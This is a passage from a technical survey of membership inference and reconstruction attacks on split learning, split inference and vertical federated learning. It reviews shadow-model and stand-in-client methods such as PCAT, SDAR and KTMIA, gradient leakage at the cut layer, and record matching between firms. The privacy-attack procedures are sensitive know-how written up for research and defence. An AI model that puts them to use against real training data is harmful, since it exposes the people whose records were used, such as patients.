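| Cut-layer outputs | For every training record | For every training record | None |
| Gradients | Computes the one it sends to the client | Receives one from the client and computes the one it sends back | None |
| Labels | For every training record | None sent, but sometimes recoverable | Only those it already has |
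| Final predictions | For every training record | None | For records it submits |
| Can query the whole model with a record of its choice | No | No | Yes, if the owners offer predictions |

An outsider who buys predictions is therefore better placed to run the original shadow attack than the server that helped train the model. In *Membership inference attacks against split inference via knowledge transfer*, Yi, Yang and colleagues describe the same obstacle after training, when the server still cannot query the target. Someone who intercepts the traffic between client and server would see the outputs and gradients but have neither the client's layers nor the server's.

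As *Guarding the Middle* (2026) points out, the U-shaped split still exposes the cut-layer outputs. Many papers call these outputs "smashed data".

Every cut-layer output in training belongs to a member, so the server has to find out whether one of them is Alice's. It doesn't need an attack model to separate members from non-members.

The server can infer membership by rebuilding a client's inputs. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) showed that an honest-but-curious server can do this knowing only the architecture of the client's layers. If a rebuilt X-ray is clear enough to match to Alice's, the server knows that she was a member. It also learns which hospital treated her, because it can always tell which client sent an output (*Unleashing the Tiger*, 2020).

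### The gradient at the cut

The gradient at the cut layer shows how well the model fits each record. Take the simplest case, in which the server has a single linear layer. It multiplies the cut-layer output $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to get one score per class, $z = Wh$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities $p$. For a record with true class $c$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

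Raising the score $z_j$ increases the last term at a rate of $p_j$. Raising the true class's score also lowers the loss at a rate of 1, through the term $-z_c$. Let $y$ be a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. The gradients with respect to the scores and the cut-layer output are then

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h} = W^{\mathsf T}(p - y)$$

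Here are two invented records, both belonging to the first of three classes.

| Record | $p$ | $p - y$ | Length of $p - y$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well fitted | (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) | (−0.05, 0.03, 0.02) | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Poorly fitted | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (−0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Each entry of $p - y$ for the poorly fitted record is ten times the matching entry for the well-fitted one, so its cut-layer gradient is ten times as long whatever the weights are. For most pairs of records, the ratio depends on $W$, which stretches some directions more than others. If the server has several layers, the chain rule multiplies $p - y$ by another matrix for each extra layer. These matrices vary from record to record and make the gradient's length a less reliable guide, but the length still falls to zero as $p$ approaches $y$.

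In an ordinary split, the length of $p - y$ gives the server little new information. The true class's entry has size $1 - p_c$, and the other entries add up to the same amount, so the length is between 1 and about 1.41 times $1 - p_c$. The server can calculate $1 - p_c$ directly because it has $p$ and the label for every training record.

The gradient matters more in a U-shaped split, where the server sees neither the labels nor the model's predictions. If the client's final part is one linear layer followed by softmax, trained with cross-entropy loss, the gradient it sends to the server is $W^{\mathsf T}(p - y)$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, $p$ the predicted probabilities and $y$ the one-hot label. The size of this gradient gives the server a rough measure of how well the model fits each record.

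The gradient can reveal the labels too, because only the true class has a negative entry in $p - y$. Erdoğan and colleagues found that the server could infer labels with perfect accuracy when the client kept only the output layer, so a U-shaped split with such a small final part does not keep labels private. *Evaluating Privacy Leakage in Split Learning* (2023) presents an attack that uses the gradients to reconstruct private input features.

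Research on models that are not split supports the link between small gradients and membership. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports that earlier work found the size of a record's gradient to be the most informative white-box sign of membership, because training drives members' gradients towards zero. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) gives the intuition that a trained model would need a larger update to fit a record it has not seen.

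Those results concern gradients with respect to the model's parameters, whereas the cut-layer gradient is taken with respect to the input to the server's half of the network. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) also considers input gradients. It argues that a large one suggests the model did not train on the record, because the model would be more confident about a slightly different one. *ImpMIA* notes that even when the attacker has the whole model, attacks based on gradient size fail if training uses strong data augmentation, such as heavily altered copies of each picture.

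A more basic problem is that a split-learning server handles gradients only for training records, which are all members regardless of gradient size. In the first pass over the data, the model has not yet fitted these records, so their gradients can be as large as those of non-members. To test Alice's membership by gradient size, the server would need the gradient for her record, which it can't compute without her cut-layer output.

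The server can use gradients to tell real training data from fake. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, examined a system for training a language model in which a trusted local machine keeps the first and last layers and a cloud server runs the middle. The local machine hides its real data among decoys, so each 80-row message contains 32 real rows and 48 decoys.

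The loss ignores the decoys, so their gradients are exactly zero, and the local machine returned those zeros to the server. In each of nine training runs, the zeros showed which rows were real in all 4,096 messages that Politis and Pappas captured. The system had passed its original privacy check, which covered only the data sent to the cloud and not the returned gradients.

This shows which rows are real but not whose text they contain, so it is not yet membership inference. An attack on the contents recovered only about one more token (a word or piece of a word) per hundred than always guessing the most common token. Politis and Pappas list membership among the risks they did not measure, because they lacked a suitable metric.

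### A shadow attack on P3SL

Few studies have directly tested membership inference by the server. Shabbir and colleagues sort attacks on split learning into data reconstruction, label inference, property inference and model manipulation, with no category for membership. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) has no such category either. In that paper, "MIA", the usual abbreviation for a membership inference attack, means model inversion, which reconstructs inputs.

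The most relevant experiment is in *P3SL* (Fan, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), which presents a version of split learning for devices with different amounts of computing power. Each client chooses its own cut layer, adds noise to its outputs, and sends them to the server with the labels.

Fan and colleagues simulated seven clients with equal shares of CIFAR-10. The network was VGG16-BN, an image classifier with about 135 million parameters. They trained a shadow model to replicate the target client's training, then trained an attack classifier on the shadow model's behaviour.

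When the shadow and target models had both trained for 50 epochs, or passes over the data, the attack's accuracy was 0.77 at the first of ten cut layers and 0.75 or 0.76 at the other nine. Fan and colleagues then fixed the cut at the fifth position and varied the number of epochs.

| Shadow model trained for | Target at 30 epochs | Target at 50 epochs | Target at 70 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs | 77% | 48.9% | 51.0% |
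| 50 epochs | 50.1% | 76% | 49.2% |
| 70 epochs | 50.9% | 48.2% | 76% |

The attack worked only when the epochs matched. Otherwise it did no better than guessing.

These figures are hard to interpret because Fan and colleagues don't specify whether the attack classifier takes cut-layer outputs, gradients, final predictions or some combination as input. They also don't say where the shadow model's training data came from. They cite Carlini and colleagues for the attack, but that attack, LiRA, compares likelihoods and does not use an attack classifier. The procedure they describe is closer to that of Shokri and colleagues.

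In the same paper, the depth of the cut barely changed membership accuracy but had a clear effect on a different attack. Fan and colleagues used Erdoğan and colleagues' method to reconstruct the clients' pictures, then scored their similarity to the originals on a scale from 0 to 1. Without added noise, the score fell from 0.53 at the first cut to 0.37 at the tenth. Reconstruction gets harder at deeper cuts because later layers discard more detail about the picture.

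That would make sense if the attack classifier used final predictions, which don't depend on where the network is cut. It is less likely to have used cut-layer outputs. The first cut comes after a single convolutional layer, which has about 1,800 parameters in the standard design, and the output of so small a layer seems unlikely to reveal membership as well as the output of ten layers.

The server in P3SL can also assemble the whole model. Every five epochs, each client uploads its layers for the server to average into a shared model, and the server can join a client's layers to its own and run any record through them. The attacks took place at epochs 30, 50 and 70, all multiples of five, when the server would just have received new layers. If the attacks used those layers, the figures of 0.75 to 0.77 are for an attacker with the whole model, much like the server in horizontal federated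 learning. They would be little evidence of what a server could do without the client's layers.

The effect of mismatched epochs doesn't fit this explanation well. Attacks that use predictions usually still work when the shadow and target models match poorly, as Salem and colleagues found with shadow models half or double the target's size. Twenty extra epochs seem like a smaller difference, and members should still tend to have lower losses than non-members.

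Hidden-layer outputs would be more fragile inputs, because two networks can do the same computation with their neurons in a different order. But a different order would normally defeat a shadow model with matching epochs too, unless it started from the same weights as the target. Neither kind of input easily explains both results, and settling the question would take a rerun with the inputs stated.

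Mismatched training gives little protection against the server, even if it weakens an attacker's ability to infer membership, as Fan and colleagues conclude. The server takes part in every epoch and can count them. In P3SL, it also tunes the training settings and sends them to the clients.

An outsider who doesn't know how many epochs the target was trained for could save the shadow model at several stages. A single run of 70 epochs passes through 30 and 50, so this requires no extra training. The outsider could then use the saved copy whose confidence on auxiliary records is closest to the target's, or train one attack classifier on examples from all the stages, though Fan and colleagues tried neither.

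Seeing a model at several stages of training can improve an attack. *Membership Inference Attacks by Exploiting Loss Trajectory* (2022) uses a record's losses at different points in training, because many non-members have a final loss as small as a member's. In split learning, a server that has the labels sees the loss on every training record in every epoch. These records are all members, however, so the server would need shadow models to learn how the losses of non-members change during training.

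The accuracy figure also doesn't show how dangerous the attack is to any one person. With equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 0.76 means that the true-positive rate exceeds the false-positive rate by 52 percentage points. The attack could identify every member while misclassifying 48% of non-members, or identify only 52% of members with no false positives. Fan and colleagues report neither rate, and the difference between these cases matters even more when members are rare among the people tested.

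Fan and colleagues also don't compare their attack with a loss threshold or a calibrated attack such as LiRA. LiRA was 63.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 in Carlini and colleagues' tests. Fan and colleagues' simpler attack reached 76%, probably because its target was much more overfitted. They don't give the target's training and test accuracy, but an L2 penalty, a common remedy for overfitting, reduced the attack to random guessing.

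### An audit of cut-layer outputs

A study of clinical data states its attack inputs clearly and finds almost no leakage. Akter, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Federated and Split Learning for Privacy Preserving Clinical Prediction*, tested whether cut-layer outputs alone reveal who was in the training set. They used three public US datasets:

- eICU, a demonstration set of intensive-care records, with death in hospital as the outcome
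- MEPS, a survey of medical spending, with inpatient care as the outcome
- NHANES, a health and nutrition survey, with controlled cholesterol as the outcome.

They divided the patients among simulated clients by diagnosis, region and survey period respectively. Each client ran two small layers and sent 32 numbers per patient to the server. The server had two output layers, one to predict the outcome with a treatment and one to predict it without.

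Akter and colleagues compared several ways of training this network and checked for leakage. In the hybrid mode, the server also averages the clients' layers after every round, as in horizontal federated learning. In the personalised version, each client adds a small adjustment that it does not share.

1. Choose a client, and take equal numbers of patients from its training set and its test set.
2. Run all of them through the client's layers and save the 32 numbers for each patient.
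3. Label each set of numbers as a member's or a non-member's.
4. Train a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to predict the label.
5. Measure its AUC on patients held back from step 4.

In the results below, the task AUC measures how well the network predicted the medical outcome, and the audit AUC measures how well the logistic regression identified members. A score of 0.5 in either column is no better than random guessing.

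| Data | Training mode | Rounds | Task AUC | Audit AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU | Split | 4 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| eICU | Hybrid | 4 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| eICU | Hybrid, personalised | 4 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| MEPS | Split | 4 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| MEPS | Hybrid | 10 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| MEPS | Hybrid, personalised | 7 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| NHANES | Split | 6 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| NHANES | Hybrid | 6 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| NHANES | Hybrid, personalised | 10 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

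All nine of Akter and colleagues' audit scores are between 0.48 and 0.52. They also tested a version with a defence that clips the outputs and adds noise. They did not run the audit on ordinary federated learning, so the study can't show whether splitting the network reduced leakage.

This test is an audit and not a shadow attack, because the logistic regression learns from actual members and non-members of the target's training set rather than from shadow models. The server could not run it. It receives members' outputs without knowing whose they are, has no comparable outputs from non-members, and lacks the client's layers, which step 2 requires. Only someone with access to the client's data and its part of the network, such as the hospital, can run the test.

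If a logistic regression can't separate members from non-members after training on true examples of each, it is unlikely to do better when trained on shadow models, which provide less information. But logistic regression is a weak method, and a negative result for it doesn't extend to other methods.

A logistic regression can only draw one straight boundary. Suppose that some combination of the 32 numbers is near 5 for members who died and near −5 for members who survived, but near 3 and −3 for the corresponding non-members. No single straight boundary separates members from non-members, although their distance from zero does. The server in this study has the outcomes and the output layers, so it could use the loss instead, but the audit used neither the outcomes nor the gradients.

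The networks also had little opportunity to memorise individual patients, because they were small and each client made one pass over its data per round, for between 4 and 10 rounds. The eICU networks had barely learned to predict deaths. Akter and colleagues warn that a stronger attacker, a different cut layer or a larger model could change the result. A harder test would train the networks for longer and give the audit classifier each patient's loss and cut-layer gradient as well as the 32 numbers.

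## Attacks on split inference without queries to the model

Suppose the hospital has finished training its X-ray network and now uses it to diagnose new patients. Layers 1 and 2 run on a device in the hospital, and a cloud company runs layers 3 to 5. The company has a copy of Alice's X-ray and wants to know whether the training set included it. As during training, the company can't run the X-ray through the hospital's layers.

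He, Zhang and Lee describe a query-free setting in *Attacking and Protecting Data Privacy in Edge-Cloud Collaborative Inference Systems*. The server doesn't know the client's layers and can't submit records to them, but it can collect records of the same kind as the training data.

A server that joins only for split inference has less information than one that took part in training, because the cut-layer outputs it receives come from new patients rather than members. It still has the trained parameters of the later layers, so an attack on Alice's membership depends on what those parameters retain about her record.

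### Querying a shadow model instead

An attacker who cannot query the model can instead train a complete shadow model and query that with Alice's record. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Membership Inference Attack Against Collaborative Inference in Industrial IoT*, presented what they call the first membership inference attack on this kind of system. Their method, transfer-inherit shadow learning, needs neither full query access nor the target's parameters. Yi and colleagues argue that an earlier scheme, in which the server queries a shadow model directly with the tested record, may work poorly because the shadow model is badly aligned with the target.

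An extreme case shows why alignment matters. Suppose the company trains a shadow model $f'$ on auxiliary data and uses nothing from the target. Whether the hospital trained on Alice's record $x$ then has no effect on $f'$. If members and non-members come from the same population, then for any set of outputs $A$

$$\Pr[f'(x) \in A \mid x \text{ is a member}] = \Pr[f'(x) \in A \mid x \text{ is a non-member}]$$

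If an attacker guesses that Alice is a member whenever the output falls in $A$, the left side is the attack's true-positive rate and the right side is its false-positive rate. The two are equal, so the attacker's advantage is zero, however accurate the shadow model is on X-rays.

The original shadow attack uses shadow models only to produce training examples for the attack model, which then classifies the target's own output. When the server can't query the target, the shadow model must also produce the output to be classified, so it needs information from the target. Distillation would transfer that information, but it requires the queries that the server can't make.

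A partly aligned shadow model gives a weak signal. Suppose the target would give Alice's true class a probability of 0.99 if she were a member and 0.90 if she were not. Even a perfect copy of the target would show a difference of only 0.09. Differences in starting weights and auxiliary data can easily hide that gap if they move the shadow model's output anywhere between 0.80 and 0.99.

### Building a stand-in client

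The server can instead keep its half of the target and replace only the missing half. He, Zhang and Lee do this as follows:

1. Collect labelled records of the same kind as the training data.
2. Create new early layers with random weights. Their design can differ from the client's, but their output must fit the server's layers.
3. Attach them to the server's trained layers, and freeze the server's layers so that training can't change them.
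4. Run the records through the joined network and compute the loss against the labels.
5. Carry the gradient back through the frozen layers and adjust only the new ones.
6. Repeat until the joined network classifies well.

With $m$ auxiliary records $x_i$, labels $y_i$ and server layers $f_{\text{server}}$, the stand-in client is the set of new layers $g$ that minimises the average loss:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(f_{\text{server}}(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

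The frozen layers were trained on the real client's outputs, so training the stand-in with them pushes it towards producing similar outputs. But many stand-ins can reach a low loss. One of them could map every X-ray of a given class to almost the same output, and the joined network would still classify perfectly. Its confidence on Alice's X-ray would then be almost the same as on any other X-ray in her class, so an attacker couldn't use it to infer her membership.

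He, Zhang and Lee reconstructed a client's inputs by searching for an image that makes the stand-in produce the cut-layer output the server received. They tested this on handwritten digits and scored how similar the reconstructions were to the originals, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

| Server's access to the client's layers | Cut after first convolutional layer | Cut after second convolutional layer |
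|---|---|---|
| Knows the parameters | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Can query them | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Neither, so it uses a stand-in | 0.64 | 0.38 |

They considered pictures with scores above about 0.3 recognisable, so the stand-in was good enough for this purpose at both cuts. They explicitly excluded membership inference from the threats they studied.

### PCAT, SDAR and SLADV

Three later attacks build the stand-in while the real network is still training. In each training round of *PCAT* (Gao and Zhang, 2023), the server chooses auxiliary records with the same labels as the client's batch and uses them to update the stand-in through the current server layers. The server updates its own layers only from the client's batch, so the client sees nothing unusual.

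Gao and Zhang compared this with training the stand-in afterwards and with training a whole network on only the server's auxiliary records. The client held the first two blocks of layers in each network. The last three columns show classification accuracy.

| Data | Auxiliary records per class | Auxiliary records alone | Stand-in trained afterwards | Stand-in trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
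| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 5 | 63.4% | 91.7% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 74.2% | 85.6% | 89.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 10 | 13.6% | 69.8% | 73.5% |

The server's layers contribute a lot, especially on Tiny ImageNet. The method in the last column requires earlier versions of these layers, so a company that receives its layers only after training can't use it.

PCAT aims to copy the client's function, reconstruct its inputs and infer its labels. For the results in the table, Gao and Zhang drew the auxiliary records from the client's private training set. This would spoil a test of membership inference because the stand-in would train directly on some members. The joined network could then make confident predictions on those members even if the server's layers retained nothing about them.

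*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* presents SDAR, an attack that uses labelled auxiliary data with no records from the client's training set. The paper first tests a plain stand-in, which has the problem described above. The joined network's loss on auxiliary data fell about as low as the real network's loss on the client's data, but the stand-in's outputs did not match the client's. A decoder trained to reconstruct images from the stand-in's outputs failed on the client's outputs.

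SDAR adds a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the stand-in's outputs from the real client's. The stand-in trains to classify well and to fool the discriminator:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{discriminator not fooled}}$$

A second discriminator helps the decoder produce realistic images. On CIFAR-10, with the client holding 15 of the network's 20 layers, the mean squared error of the reconstructed images was 0.021 for SDAR and 0.057 for PCAT. Removing the stand-in's discriminator raised SDAR's error to 0.058, so that discriminator accounts for nearly all of the improvement over PCAT.

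This makes the stand-in's outputs resemble the client's as a group, but not necessarily on any particular record, because the server never has both a picture and the client's output for it. The stand-in could pass the discriminator's test and still process Alice's X-ray quite differently from the real client. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) also fits a substitute client to the real client's outputs to reconstruct private data.

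SLADV, from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Split Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, needs no labels. It targets the U-shaped split. The server trains "shadow input layers" on a few hundred to a few thousand pictures, which can differ in kind from the client's. In each round it compares their output for one of its own pictures $x'$ with the cut-layer output $o$ that the client sent for an unrelated picture, and minimises

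$$\lVert g(x') - o \rVert_2$$

Because the two pictures are unrelated, this loss is lowest on average when $g$ gives the same output for every picture. Training evidently stopped short of that, since the attack succeeded at its intended purpose of crafting adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer). But nothing in the loss favours preserving the differences between individual records that membership inference depends on. SLADV also alters the gradients that the server returns, so that they pull the client's layers towards the shadow layers. This interferes with training, even if the client can't easily notice.

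The table compares what the four methods need. None of the researchers designed them to infer membership.

| Method | Auxiliary records | Client's cut-layer outputs | When the server trains the stand-in | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He, Zhang and Lee | Labelled | Only to reconstruct inputs | After training | Reconstruct inputs |
| PCAT | Few, labelled | Not needed to copy the client's function | During or after training | Copy function, reconstruct inputs, infer labels |
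| SDAR | Labelled, none from the client's training set | Needed | During training | Reconstruct inputs, infer labels in a U-shaped split |
| SLADV | Unlabelled | Needed | During training, with altered gradients | Craft adversarial examples |

### KTMIA

Yi and colleagues' own attack, the Knowledge Transfer Membership Inference Attack (KTMIA), published in February 2026, does use a stand-in to infer membership. The server attaches a stand-in client to its layers and trains a "reconstructed model", which they argue inherits the original model's memory of its training data. They report better results than earlier attacks on several benchmark datasets and models, including in worst-case query-free conditions, but the abstract gives no figures.

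The joined network makes the last step of the shadow attack possible again, since the server can put Alice's record through it. To interpret the result, the server needs to know how such a network treats members and non-members. It could find out by rehearsing the whole procedure on a shadow model:

1. Train a complete shadow model on known auxiliary records and cut it at the same layer as the target.
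2. Discard its early layers and train a stand-in for them on other auxiliary records.
3. Run the shadow model's members and non-members through this joined network and save the outputs.
4. Train an attack model on those outputs, or use them to set a threshold.
5. Build a stand-in for the target in the same way, run Alice's record through it and the server's layers, and apply the attack model or threshold.

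Steps 2 and 5 must leave out the records under test, because PCAT's choice of data would spoil the result. The rehearsal matters because replacing the early layers may remove much of the gap between members and non-members, which would make a threshold set on complete shadow models too strict.

Research on transfer learning makes inherited memory more plausible. In transfer learning, a developer takes a trained "teacher" network, often freezes some of its layers, and trains the rest on new data to produce a "student". Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, consider membership inference a substantial threat in this setting. The Chinese paper *面向迁移学习中特征向量差异性的成员推理攻击* describes an attack that infers membership in the teacher's training data without access to the teacher. The attack's accuracy was 0.728 on pictures of cats and dogs,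 0.632 on flowers and 0.581 on CIFAR-100. On the cats and dogs, it worked better when the student kept more frozen layers.

The comparison is imperfect because transfer learning normally keeps a network's early layers and replaces the late ones, while a stand-in attack does the opposite. The results suggest that part of a network can carry membership information into a new network, but they don't show how much the late layers carry.

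### What remains as the cut moves deeper

A stand-in attack can't extract more than the server's layers contain. Let $M$ be whether Alice is a member and $\theta_{\text{server}}$ the parameters of the server's layers. If the server builds the stand-in from those parameters and unrelated auxiliary data, then

$$I(M;\, \text{joined network's output on Alice's record}) \le I(M;\, \theta_{\text{server}})$$

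where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Moving the cut deeper in the same trained network takes layers away from the server and adds none, so the right side can stay the same or fall but can't rise. The inequality says nothing about how fast it falls. It also doesn't cover a server that kept cut-layer outputs from training, which are another source of information about members.

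The number of parameters roughly indicates how much detail the server's layers can store. These figures are for the CIFAR-10 network in the SDAR experiments, where the cut level is the number of building blocks at the client.

| Cut level | Client's parameters | Server's parameters | Server's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29,424 | 244,618 | 89% |
| 5 | 48,112 | 225,930 | 82% |
| 6 | 66,800 | 207,242 | 76% |
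| 7 | 124,912 | 149,130 | 54% |
| 9 | 273,392 | 650 | 0.2% |

Ordinary deployments are closer to the top of this table. He, Zhang and Lee note that the device usually runs only a few convolutional layers. At level 9 the server has a single output layer with 65 numbers per class, which leaves little room to store details of thousands of individual pictures.

Parameter counts would be a poor guide if some layers memorise much more than others. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*, ran a white-box attack on one layer at a time, using that layer's output and gradient. Attack accuracy rose from 55.1% at the second-to-last layer to 90.1% at the last on the 100-class shopping data, and from 50.8% to 64.5% on handwritten digits. *ImpMIA* uses only the final convolutional stages against CIFAR-100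 networks, on the reasoning that early layers learn features shared by many classes and most memorisation happens in late ones.

A server could lose many early layers and still have most of the membership information if late layers do most of the memorising, but Mazzone and colleagues' measurements don't establish that they do. Their attacker ran each record through the whole network, so the last layer's output also reflects anything the earlier layers had memorised. A strong signal at the last layer shows where the signal is easiest to read, which may not be where the network stores it. Mazzone and colleagues also trained their networks on reduced datasets to make them vulnerable.

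Experiments that change a network's layers suggest that storage is more scattered. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023), researchers reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training and checked whether the network still gave the memorised labels for mislabelled training images. Resetting the final layers made little difference. The paper concludes that memorisation is spread across layers and that its location may depend on the model and the task. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) describes similar tests on 12-layer language classifiers, in which replacing or retraining any single layer barely affected memorisation.

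These results give reason to doubt that stand-in attacks work, since a stand-in replaces several layers at once. However, the results concern whether a network still gives a wrong label it has memorised. An attacker may need only a slight difference in confidence, which could remain even when the network no longer gives the memorised label.

There is little direct evidence from split learning. The SDAR paper argues that the server's layers leak information about the client's data, because in a U-shaped split the joined network predicted the labels of the client's private CIFAR-10 pictures with about 98% accuracy. This shows that the layers had learned to recognise the ten classes, but without the accuracy on new pictures from the same source, we can't tell whether they had also memorised the training pictures.

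The paper also reports that PCAT's label predictions fell to random guessing at level 7. SDAR still reached about 98% with the same division of layers, so PCAT must have failed because its stand-in was poor and not, as the paper argues, because the server's layers held less information. Gao and Zhang found a milder decline on Tiny ImageNet, from 79.0% accuracy with one block at the client to 68.6% with four. If a membership attack weakens at deeper cuts, the cause could likewise be a worse stand-in rather than less memorization in the server's layers. The P3SL results barely changed with the cut, but they don't help settle this because the server in that system may have had the whole model.

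### An experiment to separate the two halves

A suitable experiment would randomly divide one dataset into members, non-members and auxiliary records, and train the target network on the members. It would then combine real and replacement layers of that network, run the same membership attack on each combination, and repeat the test at several cuts.

| Early layers | Later layers | What a successful attack would show |
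|---|---|---|
| Real client | Real server | The whole network leaks |
| Stand-in trained through the server's layers | Real server | A query-free server can extract membership |
| Copy trained to match the client's outputs on auxiliary records | Real server | Membership information survives when the early layers are well aligned |
| Real client | New layers trained on auxiliary records | The client's layers contain membership information |
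| New layers trained on auxiliary records | New layers trained on auxiliary records | The test has a flaw, since neither half has learned from the members |

The third combination is the most informative. Researchers who control both halves can build it, although a query-free attacker could not. If the attack succeeds with this copy and fails with the ordinary stand-in, the server's layers contain membership information and poor alignment protects Alice. If the attack fails with both while the whole network leaks, the information is probably in the client's layers or depends on both halves working together exactly as in training.

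The copy could pick up some membership information from the client, as Li and Zhang found in models trained on a target's predictions. Researchers could check for this by joining the copy to new later layers trained only on auxiliary records. If the attack did better than guessing on that network, they would have to discount the result for the third combination accordingly.

The true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate would be the most useful measure, since a server's layers might retain only a few unusual records. An evaluation should report separate results for records that are easy to memorise, such as mislabelled pictures.

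## Membership in vertical federated networks

Partners in vertical federated learning usually already know whose records are in the training set, because they match their records before training. If a bank and a shop train a model together, the bank can contribute its columns for a customer only if it knows that the shop also has a row for her. A split-learning server, by contrast, has to infer whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training set.

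### How the parties match their records

The bank and the shop want to find their shared customers without showing each other their full lists, a problem called private set intersection. Exchanging scrambled phone numbers would be unsafe because either firm could scramble every possible phone number and look for matches. One well-known protocol prevents this by giving each firm a secret number, $a$ for the bank and $b$ for the shop.

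1. Both firms use the same public function $H$ to turn each customer's ID into a number, in a system of arithmetic where raising to a power is easy but undoing it is infeasible.
2. The bank raises each of its numbers to the power $a$ and sends them to the shop. The shop raises them to the power $b$ and returns them in the same order.
3. The shop raises its own numbers to the power $b$ and sends them in random order. The bank raises them to the power $a$.
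4. The bank compares the two lists. A shared customer produces the same value on both:

$$\big(H(\text{ID})^a\big)^b = \big(H(\text{ID})^b\big)^a$$

5. The bank sends the shop the IDs of the shared customers.

Suppose the bank has 100,000 customers, the shop has 80,000, and 60,000 people use both. The bank learns who those 60,000 are, and therefore that its other 40,000 customers are not on the shop's list. It does not learn who the shop's other 20,000 customers are.

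Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* that membership inference "does not apply" to vertical federated learning because matching inevitably reveals membership. This is mostly right for the partners themselves. The bank can even tell training records from test records, since the shop sends it the IDs in each training batch and returns gradients for them.

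The disclosure can still be harmful. If the shop were a fertility clinic, the bank would learn from the match which of its customers were patients, without any attack on the model.

### Who still has something to infer

An outsider who sees the model's predictions has no list of shared customers, so membership is as secret from them as it is with an ordinary model. It also reveals more, because anyone whose record was in the training set was a customer of both firms.

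Some partners don't know who is in the overlap, because their matching protocol hides it. The firms can keep the match result encrypted, or train on everyone who appears on either list and use filler values for missing columns. With filler values, the bank may see Alice's ID in a batch without knowing whether the shop has a real record for her. Whether the bank can find out depends on what else the training protocol hides, including the gradients.

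The third case is deletion. Suppose Alice asks both firms to erase her record and remove its influence from the model. Everyone involved knows that she was a member. An auditor can use a membership attack to check whether the model still responds to her record as it would to a member's. If both firms cooperate, the auditor can have all of Alice's columns and the whole network.

### What a full shadow system needs

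*The Federation Strikes Back* (2024), a survey of federated learning, describes shadow models that imitate an entire federated training procedure. The attacker in that description collects parameter updates from clients, as in horizontal federated learning. A version for the bank and the shop would work like this:

1. Collect auxiliary records that contain the bank's columns, the shop's columns and the label for the same person.
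2. For each shadow system, draw a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train two bottom models and a top model together on the training set. One computer can do this, since dividing a network between machines doesn't change what it learns.
4. Run both sets through the shadow system and save the quantities that the attacker can observe in the real one.
5. Train an attack model on them and apply it to the same quantities for Alice.

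Collecting the records is the hard part. A rival bank has plenty of bank records but lacks its customers' shopping histories. The attacker could look for another partnership between a bank and a shop, or link two leaked databases by phone number.

Pairing one person's bank record with a stranger's shopping record would be easier, but it would destroy every relationship between the two sets of columns. This would probably weaken the attack, since Shokri and colleagues' attack became less precise when they generated every product column independently. Random pairing would keep the relationships within each firm's columns, so it might weaken the attack less, but the attacker would still need a sensible label for each invented person.

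The table shows what each attacker has when the shop holds the labels and the matching protocol is the ordinary kind.

| | Outsider | Shop (active party) | Bank (passive party) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns for Alice | Any it has collected | The shop's | The bank's |
| Labels | Any it has collected | All | None, but it may recover many |
| Parts of the model | None | Top model and its own bottom model | Its own bottom model |
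| What it sees | Predictions, if the firms offer them | The bank's outputs and the final predictions | Gradients for its own outputs |
| Knows who was in the training set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missing from its auxiliary data | Usually both firms' columns and the labels | The bank's columns | The shop's columns and the labels |

### The outsider

Outsiders may have less control over their queries to a vertical federated model than to an ordinary one, which is an important difference. As Yu, Han and colleagues describe prediction in their survey, the coordinator sends a person's ID to all the parties, and each party supplies its own columns. If outsiders also submit an ID, they can request a prediction for an existing person but can't change that person's features or submit an invented record. The survey nevertheless excludes outsiders because it considers the threat much the same as for an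 ordinary model.

This rules out Shokri and colleagues' search for synthetic records, the boundary attack and LoMime, which all depend on submitting invented or altered records.

The outsider can query the target about Alice without knowing any of her columns. A simple loss-threshold attack requires only her ID, her true label and the target's predicted probabilities. The attacker could choose the threshold using people who joined both firms after training, since they are known non-members. A calibrated attack such as LiRA also requires Alice's complete record, because the attacker has to run it through every shadow system.

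Many outsiders won't see the model's output directly. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that the finished model is usually private to the party with the labels, which pays the others for their features. An outsider might then see only a decision based on the model, such as a refused loan.

### The shop

The active party is in a much better position than a split-learning server. If the bank cooperates, the active party can send it Alice's ID and receive the bottom model's output for her real columns, even though it can't run that model itself. It can then complete the prediction and compute the loss.

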